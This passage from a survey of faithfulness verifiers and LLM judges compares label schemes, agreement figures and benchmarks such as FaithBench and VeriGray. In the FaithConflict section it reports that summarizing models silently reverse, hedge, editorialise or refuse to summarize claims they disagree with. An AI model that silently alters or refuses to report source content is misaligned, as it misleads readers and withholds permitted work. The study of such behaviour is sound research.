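*MiniCheck* goes further by changing the source instead of the claim. Suppose the claim is that a clinic opened in 2019. A model writes two sentences that support it only in combination, for example that the clinic opened a year after the library and that the library opened in 2018. It then writes one source containing both sentences and another that leaves one out. Only the first source supports the claim, and the verifier learns to tell the difference. A second method removes sentences from real documents.

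A model with only 770 million parameters, trained on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on ten datasets, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking all of the about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

With this design, the verifier can't show what is wrong. The researchers suggest splitting a sentence into single claims and checking each one, which would at least locate the error, but this lowered the small model's average to 73.3%. They left explanations for later work, arguing that a model has to detect errors correctly before anyone can rely on its explanations.

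*InFi-Check*'s trained Llama model gives richer answers than the small MiniCheck model, but at roughly 400 times the cost per text. Checking 519 summaries cost $3.90, although these texts were also much longer than MiniCheck's. The model takes about 34 seconds per summary, and 7% of its answers were in a format that a program couldn't read.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, also used binary labels. They added artificial examples in which the verifier has to combine facts from several places in the source, because they had found that MiniCheck was weak on such claims. Their verifier, ClearCheck, can reason before it answers. It started from the same Llama model as *InFi-Check*'s, which makes the two worth comparing:

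| Verifier | Training labels | FRANK, binary verdict (balanced accuracy) | Six other datasets (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck | Binary | 70.2% | 79.4% |
| *InFi-Check*, Llama | Error types | 78.9% | 77.5% |
| *InFi-Check*, Qwen | Error types | 80.8% | 83.7% |

With the same starting model, the typed version did better on FRANK, and ClearCheck, which was trained on binary labels, did slightly better on the other six datasets. The Qwen version beat ClearCheck on both, but Qwen was about 10 points better than Llama on the six datasets before any training. The training examples differed as well as the labels, so the comparison can't show which labels are better. It does show that training on binary labels can give a verifier a transferable ability to judge what a source supports, although *InFi-Check*'s own binary version didn't gain that ability.

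The scores on the six datasets also depend on how the data was cleaned. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and judged 117 of them mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. *InFi-Check* used their cleaned versions, which correct the labels and remove the ambiguous examples. In Seo and colleagues' comparison, this cleaning moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth, below several larger models that it had outscored.

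Part of that change may come from how they looked for mistakes. They reviewed an example by hand only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its label and given reasons that other models accepted. The cleaning could therefore bring the labels closer to the judgment of large models, but a wrong label that all four models agreed with would have stayed in the data.

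## Experiments on the number and wording of a judge's labels

A set of labels can be hard to apply because it is long or because its definitions are unclear. We can't separate these causes using the shortened lists, since UniSumEval introduced new definitions when it cut the number of categories. Five other studies help to separate them. Most check something other than faithfulness, and most call the model a judge rather than a verifier.

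### Three categories that overlap

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used 400 real conversations with chatbots from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Human annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers and sorted them into three categories. The researchers then told six language models that each of these 251 answers contained a hallucination and asked which category it belonged to. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, did best.

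| Category | Definition in the prompt, in brief | Cases | Gemma 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-conflicting | Differs from what the user supplied, or doesn't answer the question | 85 | 60.1% |
| Context-conflicting | Conflicts with earlier output, or contradicts itself | 9 | 0% |
| Fact-conflicting | Isn't true | 157 | 79.2% |
| **Weighted average** | | 251 | 69.9% |

The weighted average counts each category in proportion to its number of cases, so getting every context-conflicting case wrong lowered Gemma 3's score only a little. The unweighted average of Gemma 3's three scores is 46.5%. A model that always answered "fact-conflicting" would have a weighted F1 of 48.1%, and two of the six models scored lower.

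The definitions overlap. In one example, a chatbot made an algebra mistake while working out the price of a bat and a ball, and the annotators labeled the answer context-conflicting because its steps were inconsistent. In another, a chatbot gave the same formula for the energy of a falling object and a lifted one but concluded that the energies differed, and the annotators labeled the answer fact-conflicting. Each answer contradicts itself and contains a false statement, so either label would fit both.

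The models also lacked the information needed to detect context-conflicting answers, which contradict an earlier answer, because the main test gave them only one question and answer at a time. When the test included the earlier exchange, Gemma 3's F1 for this category rose to 13.1%, but its weighted average fell to 65.1%.

It is unclear how well people can apply these categories, because Ren and colleagues report no agreement figure for them. Three annotators labelled half of the conversations and reached a kappa of 0.59 on whether an answer contained a hallucination. One person labelled the other half alone. The prompt contained no labelled examples, so no test answers could have leaked into it that way.

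This study is only indirectly relevant to faithfulness, because most of the errors were false statements about the world. It shows that even a list of three labels can be hard to apply, but not whether a longer list would have been harder, because it didn't test one.

### Eight labels with visible signs

The study with the most labels had the highest agreement, and it concerns faithfulness directly. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change claims they disagree with when they summarize a text. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of short invented reports, each of which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One report in each pair contains a claim that models accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contains a version they reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A faithful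 summary reports either claim as the source states it.

The judge was Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters. It received the report, the claim and a one-sentence summary, and chose one of eight labels.

| Label | What the summary does | Merged verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Reports the claim at full strength | Faithful |
| Transparent disclaimer | Reports the claim and adds a separate note of doubt | Faithful |
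| Hedging | Weakens the claim, for example from "confirmed" to "claims" | Unfaithful |
| Editorial labelling | Calls the claim false or debunked | Unfaithful |
| Appended correction | Reports the claim, then corrects it | Unfaithful |
| Interpretive reframing | Treats the report as fiction, satire or a thought experiment | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | Declines to summarize | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | Reports the opposite claim without warning | Unfaithful |

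Five people labelled a random sample of 100 outputs with the same definitions, without seeing the judge's choices.

| Kappa between | Eight labels | Two labels, merged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The five people | 0.869 | 0.952 |
| The judge and each person | 0.859 to 0.931 | 0.947 to 1.000 |
| The judge and the majority of the five | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The rise from 0.977 to 1.000 comes from a single output. The judge matched the majority on 99 of 100 outputs with eight labels and on all 100 once the labels were merged. The labels were merged after the judge gave its verdicts, not in the prompt. A perfect score on 100 outputs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

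The sample provides even less evidence about the individual labels. The published kappas and percentages imply that about a quarter of the 100 summaries were unfaithful, so roughly 25 cases are divided among six labels.

Still, eight labels didn't prevent good agreement here. One reason is that the judge was given the claim to check and didn't have to search a summary for mistakes. Most of the labels also have a visible sign, such as a refusal, a separate note or a sentence starting with "however". The prompt defines nearly all of them with an example, and it says that leaving out the number of researchers doesn't count as hedging, because it doesn't weaken the claim. FRANK's annotators had a harder job because they had to find the error and then decide which part of the sentence was wrong.

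Even these definitions overlap, because the prompt gives "claims" as an example of hedging but also begins its example of a transparent disclaimer with "The study claims". Of the two, only hedging counts as unfaithful, so confusing them would also change the binary verdict.

Zahraei and colleagues partly fitted the list to the data. They added "interpretive reframing" after seeing summaries by Claude Sonnet, then applied it to all the outputs. The 100 test outputs came from the same collection, so the list may suit these reports better than other texts. They are less likely to have tuned the judge to the human labels, because they describe only one round of human labelling and no changes to the definitions afterwards.

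They also ran the judge on summaries of 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common failure. The human check covered only the invented reports. Agreement could be lower on the real posts, because a softened claim is probably harder to recognize than a reversed one.

The eight labels did distinguish refusals, which a reader can see, from silent reversals, which a reader can notice only by checking the source. A binary verdict would have hidden this difference. On false or prejudiced claims about health, science and social groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the reports and silently reversed 1.3%. Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters silently reversed 6.2% before a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, and 46.9% after it.

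### The same number of labels with different names

The contrast between three poorly handled categories and eight well handled ones doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the texts, models and tasks all differed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran a better controlled comparison in which ten models rated 521 sentences for toxicity on four different scales. They converted the models' ratings to a scale from 1 to 7, which people had already used to rate the sentences.

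| Scale given to the judge | Average bias | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

(Bias is how far a judge's average rating was from the human average, in either direction.)

The first two scales both have seven points, but the bias was more than twice as large with the second. The researchers suggest that models read zero as "neutral", although it means moderately toxic on this scale. More detailed prompts reduced the problem.

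The scale with 101 points did at least as well as the one with seven. Part of its advantage comes from rounding, because the human averages are fractions and a judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 can't match them exactly. Points on a scale are also ordered, so choosing an adjacent point is a small mistake, whereas "entity error" is no nearer to "predicate error" than to any other type. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about error types, but it shows that the names of the labels can matter even when their number stays the same.

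### Rewriting the definitions

Rewriting the definitions of labels can also raise agreement without shortening the list of labels. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model seems to be following. To decide whether the system made up a line of the list, a judge, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, compares the line with the original prompt, the model's response and a list of the true instructions. This is similar to judging the faithfulness of a summary, since the judge has to decide whether a text supports a statement.

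Two annotators tried the task first and had trouble agreeing on which lines were made up. The researchers rewrote the rubric to separate unsupported additions from paraphrases, implied instructions and small differences in wording. The annotators then labelled a new batch and settled their remaining disagreements, which produced reference labels for 113 lines in 18 lists. The judge did poorly against these labels at first, so the researchers also rewrote its prompt.

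| Kappa between | Before rewriting | After rewriting | Data for the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.532 | 0.746 | A new batch |
| The judge and the reference labels | 0.441 | 0.705 | The same 113 lines |

The two increases have different weaknesses. The new batch was a fair test of the rubric, because it didn't contain the cases that had prompted the changes. But it may have been easier than the first batch, and the annotators had more practice by then.

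The judge's two scores are easier to compare because they cover the same lines. But the researchers rewrote the prompt after it had failed on those lines, and they didn't test the new version on others. They also stopped once the score passed their target of 0.70, which makes a lucky result more likely to become the final one. If a fifth of the lines were made up, for example, the new prompt would have removed only about 10 of 20 disagreements, and the margin of error on the 0.705 score would be about ±0.17. GPT-5.5 later reached 0.760 on the same lines, so the judge's score isn't specific to one model.

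A definition can also be clear but wrong for the purpose. Under the published prompt, the judge should accept a line if the sources contain the same kind of instruction, even if the details are wrong. A line that reports a limit of 200 words passes when the real limit was 100. This rule makes sense for Gressel and colleagues because they count wrong details in a separate score for how many instructions the system recovered. A faithfulness verifier with the same rule would accept the claim that the clinic opened in 2018 because the source gives an opening year, even though it is a different one. A high kappa would show only that people and the judge apply the rule the same way.

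### Adding definitions and examples

*JuICE* (2026) tested definitions and examples separately, on errors in how language models write about different cultures. One story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The judge had no source to check the text against, so the study bears only indirectly on faithfulness. It is still useful because the judge had to find errors in a long text, as a verifier of summaries often does.

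The dataset contains 1,050 responses about four countries. Annotators confirmed 7,470 errors in them, which the researchers divide into seven types. Plain mistakes in language and false claims about a culture are fairly easy to check. The other five types need more interpretation and include unsuitable tone, combinations that seem out of place, and missing context.

The judge in the main experiment was Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked it to mark any cultural or linguistic errors. They then added definitions of the seven error types, examples, or both, and ran each version four times with different wording and examples.

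| Prompt | Errors found (recall) | Marked passages that were errors (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 34.0% | 59.8% | 43.1% |
| Examples of the two easier types only | 33.9% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| Definitions of all seven types | 36.7% | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| Examples of all seven types | 37.9% | 52.1% | 43.5% |
| Definitions and examples | 38.5% | 52.1% | 44.1% |

Definitions and examples together helped the judge find more errors, but also made it wrongly flag more passages. For every 1,000 real errors, it would find about 45 more and raise about 125 more false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be real errors, because the dataset included an error only if everyone who checked it agreed. F1 rose by one point, which is less than the variation of about two points between runs.

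The results were similar with two stronger judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, although the researchers ran each prompt only once. Guidance raised recall by about 5 points and lowered precision by about 4, and F1 fell by 0.9 points with one judge and 1.6 with the other. FineSurE's nine categories hadn't raised recall on summaries, but its judge had less room to improve.

When the examples covered only two of the seven error types, recall fell for four of the five types left out. The prompt contained as many example paragraphs as the one covering all seven types, so its length can't explain the difference between their results. If this happens with faithfulness too, a verifier given examples only of wrong names and dates could become worse at detecting unsupported inferences.

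But the evidence for this is weak. Overall recall barely changed, and five coin tosses produce at least four heads about 19% of the time. The error types are also uncertain. A language model assigned most of them, and on a sample of 191, its agreement with people (kappa of 0.56) was close to people's agreement with each other (0.59).

The researchers took the examples from three questions and removed every version of those questions, in all languages and countries, from the test data.

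### Longer instructions and stricter verdicts

More detailed instructions can also change which mistakes a judge makes. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the same ten models mark answers to 600 very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Each model saw the question, the answer and a verified correct answer. This resembles checking a text against its source, but the models were judging correctness, so this experiment too is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

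All three prompts used two labels. The shortest gave a minimal instruction, the middle one added more detail and four examples, and the longest added rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort, so each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. The level of effort made little difference. The researchers grouped the questions by how much the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed.

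| Prompt | Accuracy, all 600 | Accuracy, 124 clear cases | Accuracy, 47 ambiguous cases | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96.6% | 98.1% | 61.8% | 330 | 76 |
| Middle | 96.8% | 97.7% | 65.0% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 93.6% | 66.3% | 249 | 226 |

Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points from the shortest prompt to the longest, but the judges became much stricter. They accepted 81 fewer wrong answers and rejected 150 more right ones. Accepting wrong answers made up 81.3% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

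The long prompt changed the standard as well as the wording. It told the judge to check the reasoning too, and to reject an answer with a critical error even if the final result looked plausible. Some of the extra rejections may therefore be correct under the stricter rule.

This is hard to check because of how the researchers decided which verdicts were right. On 429 questions, all 60 combinations agreed and the researchers treated their verdict as correct, so no judge could be wrong, which raises every prompt's overall accuracy. On the 124 clear cases, at least 90% of the combinations agreed, and the researchers again treated the majority verdict as correct. Two thirds of the combinations used one of the shorter prompts, so a "mistake" by the long prompt on these questions means that its verdict differed from that of most other combinations.

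People settled only the 47 ambiguous cases. On those cases, the long prompt scored 4.5 points higher than the short one, but the effect of prompt length wasn't statistically significant.

Much of the harm on the clear cases came from two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 99.6% to 82.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra from 99.6% to 83.5%, and together they made more than half of all the mistakes on these questions with the long prompt. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had accepted too many wrong answers, improved from 94.8% to 98.0% with the long prompt.

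## FaithBench and VeriGray: what to do with borderline claims

Some claims are borderline even when the definitions are clear. Suppose a source says that a clinic treats more patients than any other in the city, and a summary calls it the city's largest clinic. One careful reader will accept this, while another will object that "largest" could also refer to the size of the building or the staff.

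A verifier that can only answer yes or no must label a borderline claim either faithful or unfaithful. Some researchers think this hides real uncertainty, so they give borderline claims a separate label. But people and models may apply that label inconsistently, which would only shift the uncertainty to which claims count as borderline. Two datasets of summaries, FaithBench and VeriGray, provide evidence on both points. Unlike FRANK, neither sorts errors by linguistic kind.

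### Labels for severity

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 750 summaries, one from each of ten language models for each of 75 short passages. They chose passages on whose summaries five automatic verifiers had often disagreed, because they didn't want annotators to spend time on obvious errors. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, marked the suspect words in each summary and labelled them benign, questionable or unwanted. Two or three of them read each summary.

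| Label | Meaning | Summaries, by the worst label from any annotator | Summaries, by the worst label from a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No error | 175 | 203 |
| Benign | Clearly an error, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and the reader finds it acceptable | 74 | 84 |
| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is an error | 77 | 67 |
| Unwanted | Clearly an error, and not benign | 424 | 396 |

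Each summary gets the label of its worst marked passage, with labels ranked in the order of the table. A summary with five faithful sentences, one benign addition and one wrong date is therefore labelled "unwanted".

Bao and colleagues also take the worst label across annotators, so one annotator can lower the label of a summary that the others accept. If each of three annotators independently saw an error in 10% of faithful summaries, 27% of those summaries would lose the label "consistent". In a follow-up, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) required a majority instead. The last column of the table uses this majority rule.

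The four labels mix two scales, how serious an error is ("benign" or "unwanted") and how sure the annotator is that there is one ("questionable"). An annotator who suspects, but isn't sure, that a summary adds something harmless has no obvious label for it.

The severity of an addition also depends on whether it is true. If the source doesn't mention the clinic's size, calling it the largest in the city is benign when true and unwanted when false. A verifier can't tell which it is from the source alone. The definitions are even less clear for a true statement that contradicts the source. In Bao and colleagues' example, a passage claims that water has a smell and the summary calls it odorless. They count this as a hallucination, but a reader might well welcome the correction.

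Still, the labels show differences between summarizers that a binary verdict would hide. If only unwanted errors count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B tie for third place among the ten summarizers, each with errors in 48% of its summaries. If benign and questionable errors count too, Llama stays third with 68%, while Claude falls to seventh with 83%. Claude's summaries often contained additions that readers could accept. Whether that makes it a worse summarizer depends on the reader's needs.

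### How well the annotators agreed

Bao and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for whole summaries with three different sets of labels.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

The first two figures are high enough for tentative conclusions by the usual convention, but the third isn't. "Questionable" seems to cause more disagreement than "benign", because agreement is lowest in the row that includes it, even though that row merges "benign" with "consistent". This is partly due to its definition, since when people differ on whether something is an error, some of them will be sure of their answer and won't call it questionable.

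The first row of the table apparently leaves out the borderline judgments, which an annotator with only two labels would have to put under one or the other, so the table doesn't show that two labels give better agreement than three. That comparison needs the alpha for all 750 summaries, with "consistent or benign" on one side and "questionable or unwanted" on the other. Bao and colleagues score verifiers on this division but don't report how well people agree on it.

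Some of the early disagreement must have come from annotators overlooking errors rather than from borderline claims. The annotators worked alone at first, and alpha in that round was sometimes as low as 0. They then discussed their differences, and agreement rose a lot, even though they were allowed to keep any answer they were confident in.

Verifiers did badly on FaithBench. The best one reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing scores 50%. The selection of passages partly explains this, since GPT-4o was one of the five verifiers used to find hard cases and also one of those tested. Most of the failures were missed errors that people considered clear, rather than borderline claims. For nine of 13 verifiers, more than 70% of the mistakes were summaries labelled "unwanted" that the verifier passed as consistent.

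### FaithJudge: examples from the same article

Written criteria describe errors in general terms, whereas FaithJudge, the method that Tamber and colleagues developed, shows the verifier how people labelled specific cases. Before judging a summary, the model sees the other nine summaries of the same article, with the words that annotators marked, the related parts of the article and the labels. If people had already marked "opened in 2018" in one summary of the clinic article, the model would have a good chance of noticing the same mistake in another.

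With o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, FaithJudge reached 84.0% balanced accuracy and a macro F1 of 82.1%. Without the annotated summaries, the same model scored at most 68.8% and 60.7%. These figures cover only the summaries that people had labelled consistent or unwanted. Tamber and colleagues also published how FaithJudge labelled the borderline summaries, both when it had only two labels to choose from and when it had "benign" as a third.

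| Human label | Two labels: consistent | Two labels: inconsistent | Three labels: consistent | Three labels: benign | Three labels: unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 179 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 51 | 10 | 23 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 28 | 13 | 26 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 84 | 18 | 294 |

With two labels, FaithJudge missed 19% of the unwanted summaries and wrongly rejected 13% of the consistent ones, so it tends to report too few errors. Adding back the 151 borderline summaries, with "benign" counted as faithful and "questionable" as unfaithful, lowers its balanced accuracy from 84% to about 78%.

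FaithJudge rarely applied the third label, "benign", correctly. It identified only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, and 35 of the 45 summaries it labelled benign should have received a different label. Tamber and colleagues therefore use only the version with two labels.

Having a middle label didn't keep most mistakes between neighbouring labels either. Excluding the questionable summaries, 104 of the 200 mistakes made with three labels were between "consistent" and "unwanted", the two extremes. This doesn't happen on every ordered scale. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model and a person used a four-step scale to rate how well the known facts about a user supported a claim. They disagreed on 41 of about 400 claims, and 29 of those disagreements were between neighbouring steps. One difference is that all four steps measure the same thing, whereas "benign" combines missing support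 with truth and acceptability.

The table also allows a rare direct comparison between merging labels in the prompt and merging them after the verdict. On the clear summaries, using two labels in the prompt gave 84.0%. Using three labels and merging them afterwards gave 83.5% if "benign" counts as an error and 82.2% if it counts as a pass. The two-label prompt did slightly better, but the gap is small enough that a second run might reverse it.

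FaithJudge's main limitation is that someone must already have annotated other summaries of the same article, so it can't check a summary of an article published this morning. The annotation also has to be fairly thorough, because FaithJudge catches more errors when it has more annotated summaries, though with slightly more false alarms.

General examples don't have this limitation. Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples and used the same nine in the prompt for every source, which improved 11 of the 12 models they tested. Giving FaithJudge nine annotated summaries of other articles could show how much of its advantage comes from seeing examples about the same article.

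The method suits a leaderboard, where each new model summarizes the same articles. Tamber and colleagues extended it to answers to questions and to business descriptions written from structured data, using an existing dataset with human labels. It improved balanced accuracy over a prompt without annotated examples, from 81.6% to 85.4% on the answers and from 75.1% to 85.1% on the descriptions.

The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives more recent hallucination rates for summarizers, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Nobody seems to have published FaithJudge's own accuracy on FaithBench with a newer model as the judge, so it is unclear how often it still misses errors.

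### VeriGray: claims that need outside knowledge

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that "benign" and "questionable" depend too much on the annotator's taste. One FaithBench summary gives the year of the Booker Prize as 2014, but the source says only that the prize is in its 46th year. All the annotators marked the sentence consistent, although a reader can't work out the year without knowing when the prize began. Another summary says a golfer equalled a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record was for a total of five by all the players that day. One of the four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues call it fabricated, which seems right. But they picked these cases to make their point, and they don't say how common such mistakes are.

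Their own dataset, VeriGray, replaces the question of whether a reader would accept an addition with a question about evidence. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the source alone doesn't imply it, but the source and outside knowledge together do. With *D* for the source, *E* for outside knowledge and *s* for the sentence, the definition is:

*D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s*

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Knowing the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so a reader may use the ordinary meanings of words.

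According to one source, Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963, younger than anyone before him, and had six by 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. This claim is Out-Dependent because it follows from the source only if the reader knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. The correct but unsupported election year that Maynez and colleagues found would also be Out-Dependent.

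Ding and colleagues used documents from FaithBench, kept the existing summaries and added new ones by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They then labelled 2,044 sentences.

| Label | Test | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source implies the sentence and states everything in it in equivalent words | 61% |
| Implicitly supported | The source implies the sentence but doesn't state all of it | 13% |
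| Out-Dependent | The source implies it only together with outside knowledge | 9% |
| Fabricated | Not even outside knowledge supports it, but the source doesn't contradict it | 12% |
| Contradicting | The source implies that it is false | About 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of the sentence or source lead to different labels | Under 1% |
| No fact | There is nothing to verify | The rest |

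These tests are easier to apply than FaithBench's because they leave a record of the evidence. An annotator who chose "Out-Dependent" had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing knowledge. It can still be hard to tell implication from outside knowledge, and some fields need their own rule for it. In medicine, for example, a clinician may expect a note to contain certain inferences.

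Ding and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed, so we don't know whether the tests make people more consistent. Two graduate students labelled the data and reviewed each other's work, so the final labels can't be compared as independent judgments. The researchers then had five language models look for mistakes, but only in sentences that the students had not labelled Out-Dependent or ambiguous. These two new categories were therefore checked less than the old ones. The researchers also thank a colleague who corrected dozens of errors in the labels.

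Ding and colleagues gave verifiers the seven definitions and merged the answers afterwards. On sentences that were clearly faithful or unfaithful, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, or 83.6% when it could also consult web pages. With web pages, it caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it called unfaithful were. The next best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, and MiniCheck, a small verifier trained on binary labels, had 60.8%. GPT-5 may have had a small advantage because it was one of the five models used to help find mistakes in the labels.

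All the models missed most Out-Dependent sentences and labelled most of those they missed as faithful. This fits Peisakhovsky and colleagues' finding that models accept statements that match their background knowledge even when the source doesn't contain them. A model may use background knowledge about green jackets without detecting that it has done so. Access to web pages made GPT-5's "Out-Dependent" labels more reliable but didn't help it find more of these sentences, even though the annotators had saved the pages for this purpose.

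Models can also be too strict about inference. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), an LLM judge gave low faithfulness scores to some interpretations of what a speaker felt or meant, usually on the grounds that the source didn't state them explicitly. Human raters had accepted these interpretations. The judge gave top scores to others that repeated the speaker's topic and explained almost nothing.

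### Ambiguous wording and debate between models

Ambiguous sentences were rare in VeriGray but common in a study that used a broader definition. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) defines a summary as ambiguous if it has several correct readings that lead to different verdicts. In the paper's example, Angela Merkel spoke about Europe's future after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful to the source if the phrase means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after both Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit itself.

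Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, using a list of 16 types of ambiguity. In the final labels, 131 sentences (17%) are ambiguous. The list includes common-sense inferences, which VeriGray might label as implicitly supported or Out-Dependent, so this rate and VeriGray's measure different things.

The linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous. Their kappa rose from about 0.40 to about 0.73 after two experts reviewed the answers and made the final decisions. The lower figure better shows how consistently people apply the label on their own. If each linguist had marked 17% of the sentences as ambiguous, a kappa of 0.40 would mean that when one marked a sentence, the other agreed about half the time.

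Koupaee and colleagues also built a verifier called MADISSE, in which four copies of a language model debate whether a summary is faithful. At the start, two are told that it is faithful and two that it is unfaithful. They argue for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, further copies of the model read the arguments and vote.

With Llama 3 70B, the debate raised balanced accuracy on the binary verdict by 7 to 10 points over a plain question on four sets of summaries. Most of the gain came from the assigned positions. Without them, it was 2 points or less on three of the four sets. The debate caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, as expected when a model is told to argue that a summary is wrong.

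The arguments can also help to detect ambiguity, since a sentence with a sound case on each side may have two valid readings. Koupaee and colleagues compared several ways of finding the sentences that people had called ambiguous:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask 41 times whether the summary is faithful and look for a nearly even split | 52.0% |
| Give the model the list of ambiguity types | 59.3% |
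| Look for debates in which nobody changed position | 66.1% |
| Give the model the debate arguments and the list of types | 71.4% |

A model's inconsistency between runs was almost useless as a sign of ambiguity. Even the best method isn't accurate enough to use alone. If it were equally accurate on ambiguous and clear sentences, it would find about 94 of the 131 ambiguous ones and wrongly flag about 183 of the 639 clear ones.

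When Koupaee and colleagues removed the sentences that people had marked as ambiguous, balanced accuracy on the rest rose from 79.7% to 87.5% for the debate and from 75.6% to 82.6% for the plain question. The models' agreement with human labels also rose, from an alpha of 0.53 to 0.71 for the debate. The researchers take this as evidence that ambiguity makes verifiers look worse than they are. That is probably true, but removing sentences that are merely difficult would also raise the scores, and with a kappa of 0.40 it is hard to be sure which kind they removed.

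### When a middle label is useful

Binary labels lose the most information when borderline claims outnumber clear errors. In VeriGray, 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries are fabricated or contradict the source, and another 16% are Out-Dependent or ambiguous. With only two labels, GPT-5's error rate could be 6% or 22%, depending on whether borderline sentences count as errors, which many datasets don't specify.

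Different datasets may also follow different rules, which makes scores on borderline claims hard to interpret. On the 159 examples that Seo and colleagues set aside as ambiguous, OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4% against the original labels, lower than that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Seo and colleagues found these examples partly by looking for labels that other large models disputed, so a model that agrees with those models will score low even if its judgments are sound.

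People also struggled with these disputed examples. Pairs of researchers reviewed 344 of them, including the 159 they later set aside, and at first agreed on only 52.4%. They traced 38% of the ambiguous cases mainly to incomplete or indirect information in the source, 30% to wording, 20% to outside knowledge and 10% to numbers, such as whether "1,000" is a fair report of 1,000.3. If all of these shared a single middle label, an editor couldn't tell from it whether to look up a fact, rewrite a sentence or accept a rounded number.

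The evidence against a middle label for borderline claims is about as strong as the evidence for it. People agree less when they use one, and models rarely use it correctly. These problems matter a great deal if the label counts toward a score, and less if it is only used to choose which sentences a person should read.

Ding and colleagues tested a use of this second kind. They treated "explicitly supported" as the verifier's most confident answer and measured how often sentences with that label were unfaithful. For GPT-5 with web pages, the rate was below 4%, and the label covered more than 60% of the sentences. An editor who can tolerate that error rate could read only the remaining sentences, regardless of whether the verifier had called them implicitly supported, Out-Dependent or ambiguous.

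## Clinical notes: permitted inference and missing facts

A short list of criteria can fail even when its definitions are clear and the verifier applies them correctly. A criterion may be so literal that it rejects statements readers want, or the list may omit a serious kind of error. Both problems arise with clinical notes written from recorded consultations. A good note often contains conclusions that nobody said aloud, so the claims that VeriGray treats as borderline are routine in these notes. A note can also leave out a drug allergy even if everything it states is accurate.

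### A literal verifier and one that allows inference

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts. The notes had the usual four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. A verifier then checked the notes under two sets of instructions.

The first set of instructions told the verifier to mark any claim that nobody directly stated in the conversation as hallucinated. Under the second set, a claim also counted as supported if it was a paraphrase, a medical equivalent or an inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The verifier had to look for a match anywhere in the transcript's facts, then consider whether the claim was a reasonable inference, and call it hallucinated only if both checks failed. It still had to reject contradictions,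 diagnoses that didn't follow from the symptoms, tests nobody mentioned, and drugs or doses with no equivalent in the transcript.

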